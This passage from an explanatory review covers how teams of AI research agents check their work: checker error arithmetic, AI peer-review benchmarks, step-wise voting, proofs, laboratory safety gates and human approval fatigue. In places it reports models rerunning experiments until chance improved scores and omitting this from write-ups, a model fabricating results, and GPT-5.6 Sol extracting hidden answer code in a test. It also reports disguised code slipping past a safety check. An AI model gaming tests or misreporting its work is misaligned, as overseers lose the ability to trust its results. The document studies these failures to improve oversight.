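A program could also warn a team that it is about to agree too early. Pitre and colleagues trained one on changes in agents' answers and stated confidence, but not on the text of their messages. It classified 66% of debates correctly, compared with 56% for a program that never gave a warning. They did not test whether acting on the warnings improved the answers.

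In the battery study, the agent that found an 8-point benefit should record its result, the batch log and its reason for excluding the six cells. The other agents should check the log and repeat their analyses without the contaminated cells, rather than change their answers because it sounds confident or outvote it because it is alone.

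## Checking the work

An agent that disagrees with its team needs a way to show that it is right. Verification tests a result against evidence or computation, whereas a vote only measures agreement. The table lists six kinds of check, starting with those that depend most on agents' own judgement.

| Check | Example from the battery study | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The analysis agent rereads its own report | Mistakes that the agent would make again |
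| Review by another agent | A reviewing agent reads the report and figures | Blind spots that both agents share |
| Independent recomputation | Another agent writes its own script and calculates capacity from the raw readings | Faults in the readings themselves |
| Executable tests | A program confirms that the script gives the right answer on simulated data | Anything that nobody wrote a test for |
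| Formal proof | A program confirms that a formula for capacity loss follows from its assumptions | Assumptions that do not fit real batteries |
| New experimental data | The rig tests fresh cells from a clean batch | Faults in both experiments, such as a bad calibration |

A team usually needs several kinds of checks. A proof checker leaves almost no room for judgement, but it cannot detect a contaminated cell. A reviewing agent might ask about contamination but miss a wrong number that a short script would find.

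### What a checker saves and costs

Suppose a study has five subtasks, and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. At least one subtask is wrong in 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of runs. If a checker catches 80% of the errors and the team fixes those, 1% of subtasks remain wrong, and the share of runs with an error falls to 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

A checker that uses the same model or sources as the workers may miss the same errors they do. If it catches only 40% of errors, 3% of subtasks remain wrong and 14.1% of runs contain an error.

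These figures assume that the checker never flags correct work. Suppose instead that it flags 10% of correct subtasks. In 100 subtasks, the better checker flags four of the five wrong ones and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 correct ones, so about 70% of its flags are false alarms. Each false alarm wastes time, and the repair may spoil work that was right. The chance that a subtask ends up wrong is then:

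0.05 × (1 − c) + (0.05 × c + 0.95 × f) × r

Here c is the share of errors the checker catches, f is the share of correct subtasks it flags, and r is the chance that a subtask is wrong after a repair. The table shows how many five-part runs end with at least one error.

| Checker | No false alarms, perfect repairs | 10% false alarms, 5% of repairs wrong | 10% false alarms, 20% of repairs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
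| None | 22.6% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 4.9% | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| Catches 40% of errors | 14.1% | 16.6% | 23.8% |

When repairs are poor, using the weaker checker is worse than having no checker. A team can avoid much of this damage by confirming that a flagged error is real before changing anything, for example by recalculating the disputed number.

### How well agents review research

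Researchers usually test reviewing agents by planting errors in real papers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), for example, one error changes a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times, and another reverses a statement that the training and test data did not overlap.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They compared twelve reviewers, including their own multi-agent system, Skepthical. Its agents read the cited papers, check equations with algebra software and recalculate numbers with code. The table shows the share of planted errors that seven of the reviewers found in the astrophysics papers.

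| Reviewer | Instructions | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 4% | 13% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 9% | 56% | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 22% | 80% | 74% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 21% | 79% | 55% | 53% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 9% | 42% | 19% | 29% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 27% | 91% | 71% | 61% |
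| Skepthical | Built into its agents | 47% | 80% | 74% | 71% |

Agents did not always use the tools they had. Claude Code could run code in both conditions, but it wrote no scripts when given one sentence of instructions and 21 when given detailed instructions. It could also download the cited papers but never did. Skepthical always has to read them, which probably explains its lead on citations in astrophysics. That lead disappeared on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models' training data already covered that literature well.

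Skepthical's results are only weak evidence that a team of agents reviews papers better than one agent. A single call to GPT-5.5 with a 471-word prompt found 69% of the astrophysics errors and 76% of the machine-learning errors, compared with 71% and 77% for Skepthical. But on papers without planted errors, 3% of Skepthical's flags in astrophysics and 4% in machine learning were clearly false, compared with 17% and 21% for the single call. The judging may have favoured Skepthical, because the researchers used its own mathematics module to judge flags about mathematics.

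Flags about mathematics were the least trustworthy. Of those the stronger reviewers raised, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general problems.

Other studies found similar limits. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight fields, and its best system caught 71.6% of the errors. Detection was much lower in *ProReviewer* (2026), where each of 115 papers had an error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer caught 27%, although it used a small model.

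Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) examined 26 mathematics and computer science papers with real errors that led to corrections or retractions. A single model call would have caught more than half of the 29 errors. The errors were in equations and proofs, so the result is a poor guide to experimental research.

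### How far reviewers disagree

Different models often find different errors. Zubeldia and colleagues measured how much the errors caught by six reviewers or groups of reviewers overlapped. They used a correlation that is 1 if two reviewers or groups catch exactly the same errors and 0 if they overlap no more than chance would predict. The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. For errors in citations and numbers, the correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions was only about 0.04.

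A second reviewer that uses a different model can catch many errors that the first misses. Together, the six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested caught 83.3% of errors, nearly 12 percentage points more than the best single model. All of Litvak's systems together caught 93 of 100 errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system reported that it was missing. The missing temperature in the battery study is the same kind of error. A checklist of required facts would be a better safeguard than another general review.

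Combining several reviewers' findings also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. When Nguyen and colleagues released their reviewing tool to the public, users complained most often about false alarms and trivial criticisms. Published figures on false alarms vary widely. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported 316 mistakes in 60 published papers, and people confirmed 263 of them. The same checker found 60% of 90 planted errors.

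At the other extreme, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that the open model Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in almost every article from eight journals. Many of those articles may well contain mistakes, since the papers in *To Err Is Human* averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each. But a checker that flags almost every paper cannot help a team decide which results to trust. A checker should have to identify a specific error and explain how it affects the conclusion.

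### Agents' reports of their own results

An agent's description of its own work is particularly weak evidence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

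Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both acknowledged in their logs that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both models also exaggerated how new their methods were, so the researchers had to check every result.

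As with the champions in AutoScientists, a lucky score can make a useless method look effective. If random variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the true average. A reviewer who saw only that run would find nothing wrong with it. The team should record every attempt and retest the chosen version.

The problem extends beyond this experiment. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5.6 documentation that the model fabricated research results in some cases.

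### Voting at every step

A team can also repeat each small step and vote on the answer, which stops an error before later steps build on it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how MAKER used this approach to solve the million-step Tower of Hanoi puzzle mentioned earlier.

In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER works as follows:

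1. An agent receives the strategy, the position of every disk and the previous move. It gives the next move and the resulting position.
2. Software discards the answer if it is too long or has the wrong format.
3. More agents answer the same question until one answer leads every other by three votes.
4. The winning position goes to agents working on the next move.

The agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was already dated.

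If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose each agent gets a step right 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the agents have practically no chance of completing a million-step puzzle. If they vote on each step until one answer leads by three votes, a step goes wrong about once in a billion times, and they complete the puzzle about 99.9% of the time. As with any majority vote, this works only if the right answer is more likely than the wrong one.

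The formula also assumes that agents make mistakes independently. In two trials on the same 10,000 steps, no step was wrong both times. But in the full run, before the software discarded long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long or badly formatted answers therefore removed some of the correlated errors.

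*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes a similar method for business tasks. Five agents, preferably using different models, perform each small task. Software groups answers with similar meanings and selects the largest group. It can request up to 13 answers if the vote is close. The paper reports that this reduces the error rate from 5% to 3.4 per million, the Six Sigma standard.

That figure is calculated rather than observed, and it assumes that errors are independent. But the paper also estimates a correlation of 0.08 between models from different families. Its formula for correlated errors then gives a minimum error rate of 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 per million, no matter how many agents vote.

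### Which research tasks suit voting

Voting at every step works best when steps are small enough to compare, errors are mostly independent, and the correct answer has a known form. Some research tasks meet these conditions, but many of the most important do not.

| Task | Can software compare the answers? | Are errors likely to be independent? | Does the answer have a known form? |
|---|---|---|---|
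| Copying a capacity value from a paper | Yes | Mostly, if the source is clear | Yes |
| Converting between units | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Deciding whether a paper meets a search rule | Yes | Less so, because a vague rule can mislead every agent | Yes |
| Choosing a statistical model | Only partly | No, because models may share the same habits | Often not |
| Explaining why six cells failed early | Only partly | No, if all the agents lack the same fact | No |

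Meyerson and colleagues recognise this limit. They gave the agents a correct strategy, so the experiment tested whether agents could carry out a plan, not devise one. Research teams rarely have a strategy they know will work.

A direct test, when available, is better than a vote. For example, a simple program could check every move in the Tower of Hanoi. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between MAKER's voting, which makes errors unlikely by repeating the work, and checks that certify a result.

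### Tests and proofs

An executable test gives the same result however confident an agent is, but it covers only what its author thought to include. Suppose the battery analysis script correctly calculates averages, handles missing readings and recovers a known effect from simulated data. It could pass tests for all of these and still include the contaminated cells. Its results would then describe what happened in all 24 cells, not whether the salt helps.

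*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found this gap in two research projects. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions, and the original researchers rejected both papers. Agents can also pass a test by cheating. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer to a task.

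Mathematics has a stronger kind of check. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and rules, regardless of how long the proof is or how many agents believe it. If the claim is stated correctly, a proof that passes the checker proves the claim.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended claim. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. An agent writes that there are infinitely many numbers p for which p or p + 2 is prime. The checker would accept a proof of this much easier claim, which needs only one prime in each pair. Someone who understands the question therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim.

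The same risk is larger when a proof describes something in the world. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) describes a certificate with three parts: a theorem, a map that links its symbols to parts of a real system, and a derivation that a program can replay. Replaying the derivation cannot show that the map is accurate. A formula for capacity loss may follow from assuming a constant temperature, but the rig may not have kept the temperature constant.

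Even a reliable tool helps only with the claims selected for checking. Skepthical's number-checking agent identified 27 of the 36 wrong numbers that the whole system found in astrophysics papers. It missed the other nine because it had not selected them. The mathematics agent identified only 7 of 31 mathematical errors, and agents that simply read the paper found most of the rest.

Data analysis therefore needs checks on the data and the question as well as the code. In the battery study, a program can confirm the dataset version and recalculate the averages, while another agent checks each cell against the preparation log. If contamination leaves too few cells for a clear answer, the team needs to measure new, clean cells with and without the salt, all at the same temperature.

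### What a useful check records

A useful record of a check includes the claim, the evidence, the method, the verdict and what must happen next, because a verdict of "approved" alone does not show what the checker examined. Here is such a record for the battery study.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The salt does not improve capacity after 500 cycles |
| Evidence | Dataset 3f9a, the raw readings and the preparation log |
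| Method | Recalculated both averages with a new script and matched every cell to its batch; one analysis attempted |
| Verdict | Inconclusive: the arithmetic is correct, but six of the 12 cells with the salt came from a contaminated batch |
| Next step | The technician decides whether to exclude the six cells; the writing agent must not report a conclusion until then |

Checkers need an "inconclusive" option because otherwise they have to pass or reject claims that the evidence cannot settle. Zubeldia and colleagues used a similar approach to score the reviews in their study. Three models judged whether a review had found each planted error, and recorded their confidence, the matching passage and their reasons. Uncertain or divided verdicts, which occurred for 35% of the errors, went to a judge that could read the whole paper. The judge changed only 2.7% of all verdicts. This low rate is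 partly expected because the judge was one of the three original models.

The next step matters because agents often find a problem and then do nothing about it. Some of the errors missing from *ProReviewer*'s final review were in its review log. The verifier in Runtime Agent Coordination could not block work, but if the battery team's software enforces the last field of the record, the writing agent cannot submit its report until the technician has decided about the six cells.

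## Laboratories and other research where mistakes are costly

Research is high-stakes if an action cannot be undone, a sample or instrument is scarce, or a false result would guide treatment or further work. For example, a team cannot recover a battery that has caught fire the way it can rerun a faulty calculation within minutes.

A check is worth the delay it causes when

p × c × L > D

Here p is the chance of a serious mistake, c is the share of such mistakes the check catches, L is the loss from a mistake and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose a script has a 2% chance of a serious mistake and a reviewer would catch 80% of them. If a mistake means an hour-long rerun, the review saves about a minute on average, so a ten-minute review isn't worthwhile. If a mistake destroys a sample that takes 90 days to replace, the review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 90 = 1.4 days, so even a review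 that takes a day is worthwhile.

The three features also affect when the check should happen.

| Feature | Effect on the trade-off | Example from the battery study |
|---|---|---|
| The action cannot be undone | The check has to come before the action | Software confirms the temperature limit before heating a cell |
| The sample or instrument is scarce | A trial run on something cheaper is worth the extra time | The team tests the script on spare cells first |
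| A false result would guide treatment or further work | The experiment can go ahead, but the result has to wait for its checks | A manufacturer receives no conclusion until the controls pass |

Delay can also be dangerous, so while risky actions should be hard to start, they should be easy to stop. For example, nobody should have to wait for approval to stop an overheating cell.

### An autonomous study of quantum spins

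Agents can hold back a result that looks successful. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that studied atomic defects in diamond. Each defect has a spin, a quantum property that microwave pulses can change and laser light can read out. People assembled the equipment and set the operating limits, and a safety agent had to approve each experiment.

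| Agent | Model | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers | GPT-5.6 | Suggest research questions without seeing each other's ideas |
| Principal investigator | GPT-6 | Chooses the question, develops the theory and judges the evidence |
| Computational researcher | GPT-6 Astra | Checks the mathematics separately |
| Experimentalist | Claude Fable 5 | Writes the control software and takes the measurements |
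| Manager | Claude Opus 5 | Passes documents between agents and helps plan experiments |

The principal investigator rejected 75 proposals in about 30 hours. Although the proposers worked separately, 52 of their first 56 new proposals repeated a few ideas that the principal investigator kept rejecting. When the manager told the proposers to avoid those ideas, their next nine proposals covered seven new directions.

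The chosen question was how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the response of a large group of spins to any sequence of up to L pulses. The pulses differ only in phase, and each spin may respond to them with a slight error. The original proposal showed that 8L² + 6L + 1 measurements would be enough. The principal investigator then proved that the minimum is L² + 1, which reduces the number from 91 to 10 for L = 3.

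The proof assumes that each spin's error stays the same throughout a sequence. The computational researcher rebuilt the result separately for five and six pulses and got 26 and 37, as the formula predicts. It also tested the assumption in a simulated six-pulse case, where prediction errors stayed at the level of the measurement noise if hidden phase changes were no larger than about 1.2°.

The principal investigator rejected the first experimental design because ordinary interpolation, which estimates values between measured points, would have given the same predictions as the theory. The manager suggested redesigning the experiment instead of stopping. The new design used ten calibration measurements to predict four other signals, for which the theory and interpolation gave different predictions.

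Before any measurements, the principal investigator set ten accuracy criteria. A combination of the four signals had to be within 20% of its predicted value, and each signal could differ from its own prediction by at most 30% of the combination's predicted value. There were also controls, such as checking that shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount left the signal unchanged. If any control failed, the result was inconclusive, however accurate the predictions were.

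| Run | Method | Accuracy criteria | Phase controls | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Two programs alternate every ten minutes | All ten passed | Failed | Inconclusive |
| First pilot | The programs alternate every 30 seconds | Not used | Failed | Method needs more work |
| Second pilot | One program makes the phase changes itself | Not used | Passed | Method ready |
| Final run | Six hours with the improved method, in randomised order | All ten passed | Passed | Theory supported |

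The experimentalist found that the signal had drifted during the first run. It rose by 7.6% over the morning and jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The two programs had measured it at different points in the drift. The agents were partly responsible because they had replaced an earlier plan for randomised 66-second cycles with the ten-minute schedule.

They did not relax the criteria for the final run. The combined signal was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a count per shot. The theory had predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and interpolation had predicted zero.

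These agents found a serious flaw in their own work and acted on it, which most of the agents studied by Fei and colleagues failed to do. But one study cannot show how often agents will do this. The study did not compare the team with a single agent or a team without separate roles, so the success may owe more to the strong models or the strict rule about failed controls than to how the team was organized. The final run supported the conclusion that the first run had suggested, so the extra work made the result more trustworthy but did not change it.

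The checks could also have missed a mistake in the experimentalist's reports. The principal investigator judged the experiment from those reports, and the raw photon counts stayed on the instrument's computer.

### Calculating the expected signal first

A prediction can also help an agent decide whether noisy data contains a signal. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments*, Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent 96 measurements of diamond defects. Of these, 24 contained a resonance, which is a change in the light at a particular microwave frequency, and 72 did not. The table shows how often the agent reported a resonance in those 72 when it had only the data and the pulse sequence.

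| Model | Low reasoning effort | Highest reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.9% | 45.4% |

More reasoning led to more false alarms, perhaps because it gave the models more chances to explain noise as a signal. When the agent had to calculate the expected signal before judging, the false alarm rate stayed below 4% for every model and level of effort. The instructions for this test also included facts about the equipment, which helped in most cases even without the calculation.

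### How Robin divides the work

A false result matters more when it could influence treatment. FutureHouse's Robin looks for new uses for existing drugs. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the system, and *Nature* published the work in May 2026. The system has three specialised agents: Crow writes short literature reports, Falcon writes detailed ones and Finch analyses data.

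1. Crow answers general questions about a disease, and Robin uses the reports to suggest ten possible causes.
2. Crow describes a laboratory test for each cause. A language model compares the reports in pairs to rank them.
3. Robin suggests 30 drugs for the top-ranked test. Falcon evaluates each drug, and the language model ranks them.
4. People choose drugs from the top of the list, run the experiment and upload the data.
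5. Finch can analyse the data ten times, starting afresh each time, and a further analysis combines the results.
6. Robin uses the combined result to suggest follow-up experiments and more drugs.

Ghareeb and colleagues used Robin to study dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested treating it by helping retinal cells clear away debris. The first round of tests found a drug that did this, and the second found a stronger one, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

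Repeating the analysis is useful because analysts make judgement calls, such as which cells to exclude. In a study of gene activity, Finch ran eight analyses and counted how many flagged each gene. Like any vote, this count cannot remove errors that all the runs share.

Finch found that ripasudil increased debris clearance 7.5-fold, while a human analyst found a 1.75-fold increase. The analyst also subtracted a background signal, but that signal was too small to explain the gap. Both results favour the drug, but a researcher choosing a dose or comparing it with other drugs would need to know which figure is right.

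*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven", which overstates Robin's independence. People ran the experiments, used fluorescent beads instead of the retinal material Robin had suggested, and prepared the gene data. Experts also wrote the instructions that Finch relied on heavily. Robin called its agents in almost the same order every time, so its developers turned it into a fixed pipeline.

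### Limits outside the model

People run Robin's experiments, but in a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out the physical steps. *Safe-SDL* (2026) points out that traditional safety rules assume a person is there to notice a hazard and intervene. Some hazards, such as transparent glassware, are also hard for a machine to see, according to the safety benchmark *LABSHIELD* (2026).

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots make and test new materials overnight. According to Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, work stops if a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student receives an alert. The student can check the cameras and try to fix the problem from home. But stopping safely does not prevent false conclusions. A 2023 paper about the laboratory needed a correction after other researchers questioned whether the materials it described were new.

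Large facilities have even more reason to be careful. The Advanced Light Source in California is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. An interruption to its beam usually lasts at least 30 minutes and affects dozens of experiments, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025).

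The agents write a complete plan before using any tools. By default, they can read data but not change settings, and an operator must approve every script that would change them. The facility can set limits on each control, and the system saves its code, results and logs. In one test, the agents prepared an hour-long experiment in a few minutes instead of several hours. The test shows that the method can work, but not how often it would cause an interruption.

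Success rates in data analysis are a poor guide to whether a multi-agent system can safely control equipment. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that a multi-agent system at the BESIII particle-physics experiment has a success rate above 90% in completing analyses. A failure rate near 10% may be tolerable when researchers can rerun an analysis, but it would be far too high for a system that can switch off an accelerator.

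Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, tested stricter controls on equipment that traps charged atoms. An agent writes a control script, and a separate program runs it in a simulation and compares every command with the device's limits. If every command passes, the program issues a single-use permit for that exact script. If the simulation is inconclusive, the program blocks the script and refers it to a person. People must also approve especially sensitive actions, and the agent cannot access the oven that supplies the atoms.

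In one test, this program approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts, although with a sample of that size, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as about 0.5%. In adversarial tests, the program blocked every direct command that exceeded a set limit, but some disguised code evaded an earlier check.

The simulation also cannot guarantee the safety of a script whose actions depend on the light detector's reading, because the simulated reading is always zero. Limits built into the equipment provide another layer of protection. In *Lightfall* (2026), a control system for X-ray experiments, the device controllers reject unsafe commands whether they come from an agent or a person.

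### Safe experiments with wrong results

An experiment can stay within every limit and still fail. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote instructions for a machine that builds mirrors from thin layers of ruthenium and carbon. Each pair of layers had to be 6.85 nanometres thick, give or take 3%.

The agent's first recipe passed every safety check, but two mirrors made from it had layers about 20% too thick. The machine was depositing carbon 30% faster than the laboratory's outdated records indicated. The agent corrected the recipe after receiving X-ray measurements of the mirrors, and the error fell to 2.3% in the next mirror and 0.8% in the one after. People entered the measurements in records that the agent had no permission to edit.

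The researchers found 16 defects in the software, records and instructions around the agent. Several could mislead a person as easily as an agent:

- The software accepted one type of command and then silently ignored it, leaving a power supply off when the sender believed it was on.
- An abort command returned immediately, but the machine took about 30 seconds to shut down.
- A pause after a fault did not close any valves or stop the gas.

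A stop command is therefore safe only if someone has defined what the machine should do when it stops, and software confirms that the machine has done so. The agent should also confirm every other important command by reading the equipment's state afterwards. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, but the paper reports the software's faults in detail.

People also made mistakes. An operator once forgot to load the glass for the mirror, and the machine ran the whole process on an empty holder. Neither the agent nor the safety software could detect that the glass was missing.

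### What human approval adds

Nature Asia reports that the developers of Robin and Co-Scientist intend always to keep a scientist in the loop. Having a scientist there is most useful when that person has information the agents lack. In the first mirror run, the agent received an outdated reading from the power supply, so it could not tell that the machine had failed to start depositing material. Penkov noticed the failure and ordered a stop.

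People can also suggest an explanation an agent has missed. In one of three diamond experiments by Isogawa and colleagues, the agent needed human advice to identify a calibration error that might explain its signal. Newer models may need less of this help. When the researchers later gave models the files from that experiment, GPT-5.4 suggested the explanation in at most 20 of 100 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol in up to 55. Wang and colleagues found that their agent usually had the relevant physics knowledge but sometimes needed an operator to tell it to change its approach.

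Approval is much less useful when people see only what the system shows them, a problem that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes to poor design. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files. Weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request for approval did not explain what the action would do; some cases involved both.

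Software workers interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described giving up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that people may start to trust automated results too much, and that the workload grows with the number of agents.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simple model to show how more approval requests can make a system less safe. In one version, a reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. At the 45th request, the chance is 60%.

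Turan applied this model to 125 actions by coding agents. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through. When the system sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review, 42% got through. The result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in real people.

Most of this evidence comes from software, where an agent may ask for permission hundreds of times a day. A technician who approves one experiment a week has more time to think. Still, it makes sense to save human attention for decisions that need it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes alternatives to approving each action, including reviewing the whole plan in advance and flagging irreversible steps. Approval requests should also describe an action's effect, because "Heat six irreplaceable cells to 60 °C" is easier to judge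 than a page of code.

### A risky experiment step by step

Suppose the battery team wants to know whether the salt still helps at 60 °C. This experiment has all three high-stakes features, because overheating could start a fire, the team has only enough salt for 12 more cells, and a manufacturer will use the result to choose an electrolyte. The team decides to test six cells with the salt and six without it, and saves the remaining salt for six more cells.

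| Step | Who may act | What the team records | What stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The experiment agent | The expected result, controls, acceptance criteria and temperature limit | A missing control or criterion |
| Review | A checking agent that uses a different model | A verdict with reasons | A design that cannot separate the effect of the salt from other causes |
| Simulation | Control software | Every command in the script | A command beyond a limit, or one that the simulation cannot judge |
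| Approval | The technician, after inspecting the rig and cells | The technician's name and the version of the script | Any objection; any later change to the script cancels the approval |
| Trial run | Control software, using spare cells without the salt | Temperatures and readings from a reference cell | A reading that drifts beyond the agreed limit |
| Main test | Control software; any agent or person may request a stop | Sensor readings, commands and alarms | A separate cut-off at 62 °C, lost contact with the sensors, or a stop request |
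| Restart after a stop | The technician | The cause of the stop and the state of every cell | A cause that nobody has explained or fixed |
| Analysis | The analysis agent, then the checking agent with its own script | The dataset version and every analysis attempted | A failed control, which makes the result inconclusive |
| Release | The scientist in charge | The conclusion, its limits and any objections | An unresolved blocker |

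If the run stops, the rig switches off the charging current, keeps the cooling on and confirms both with its sensors. It does this without waiting for an agent or a person.

Suppose the cells with the salt last longer, as the team predicted, but the reference cell's reading has drifted by 3%, above the 1% limit. The analysis agent must record the result as inconclusive. The technician finds and fixes a faulty sensor, and the team repeats the test with the reserved salt and the original criteria.
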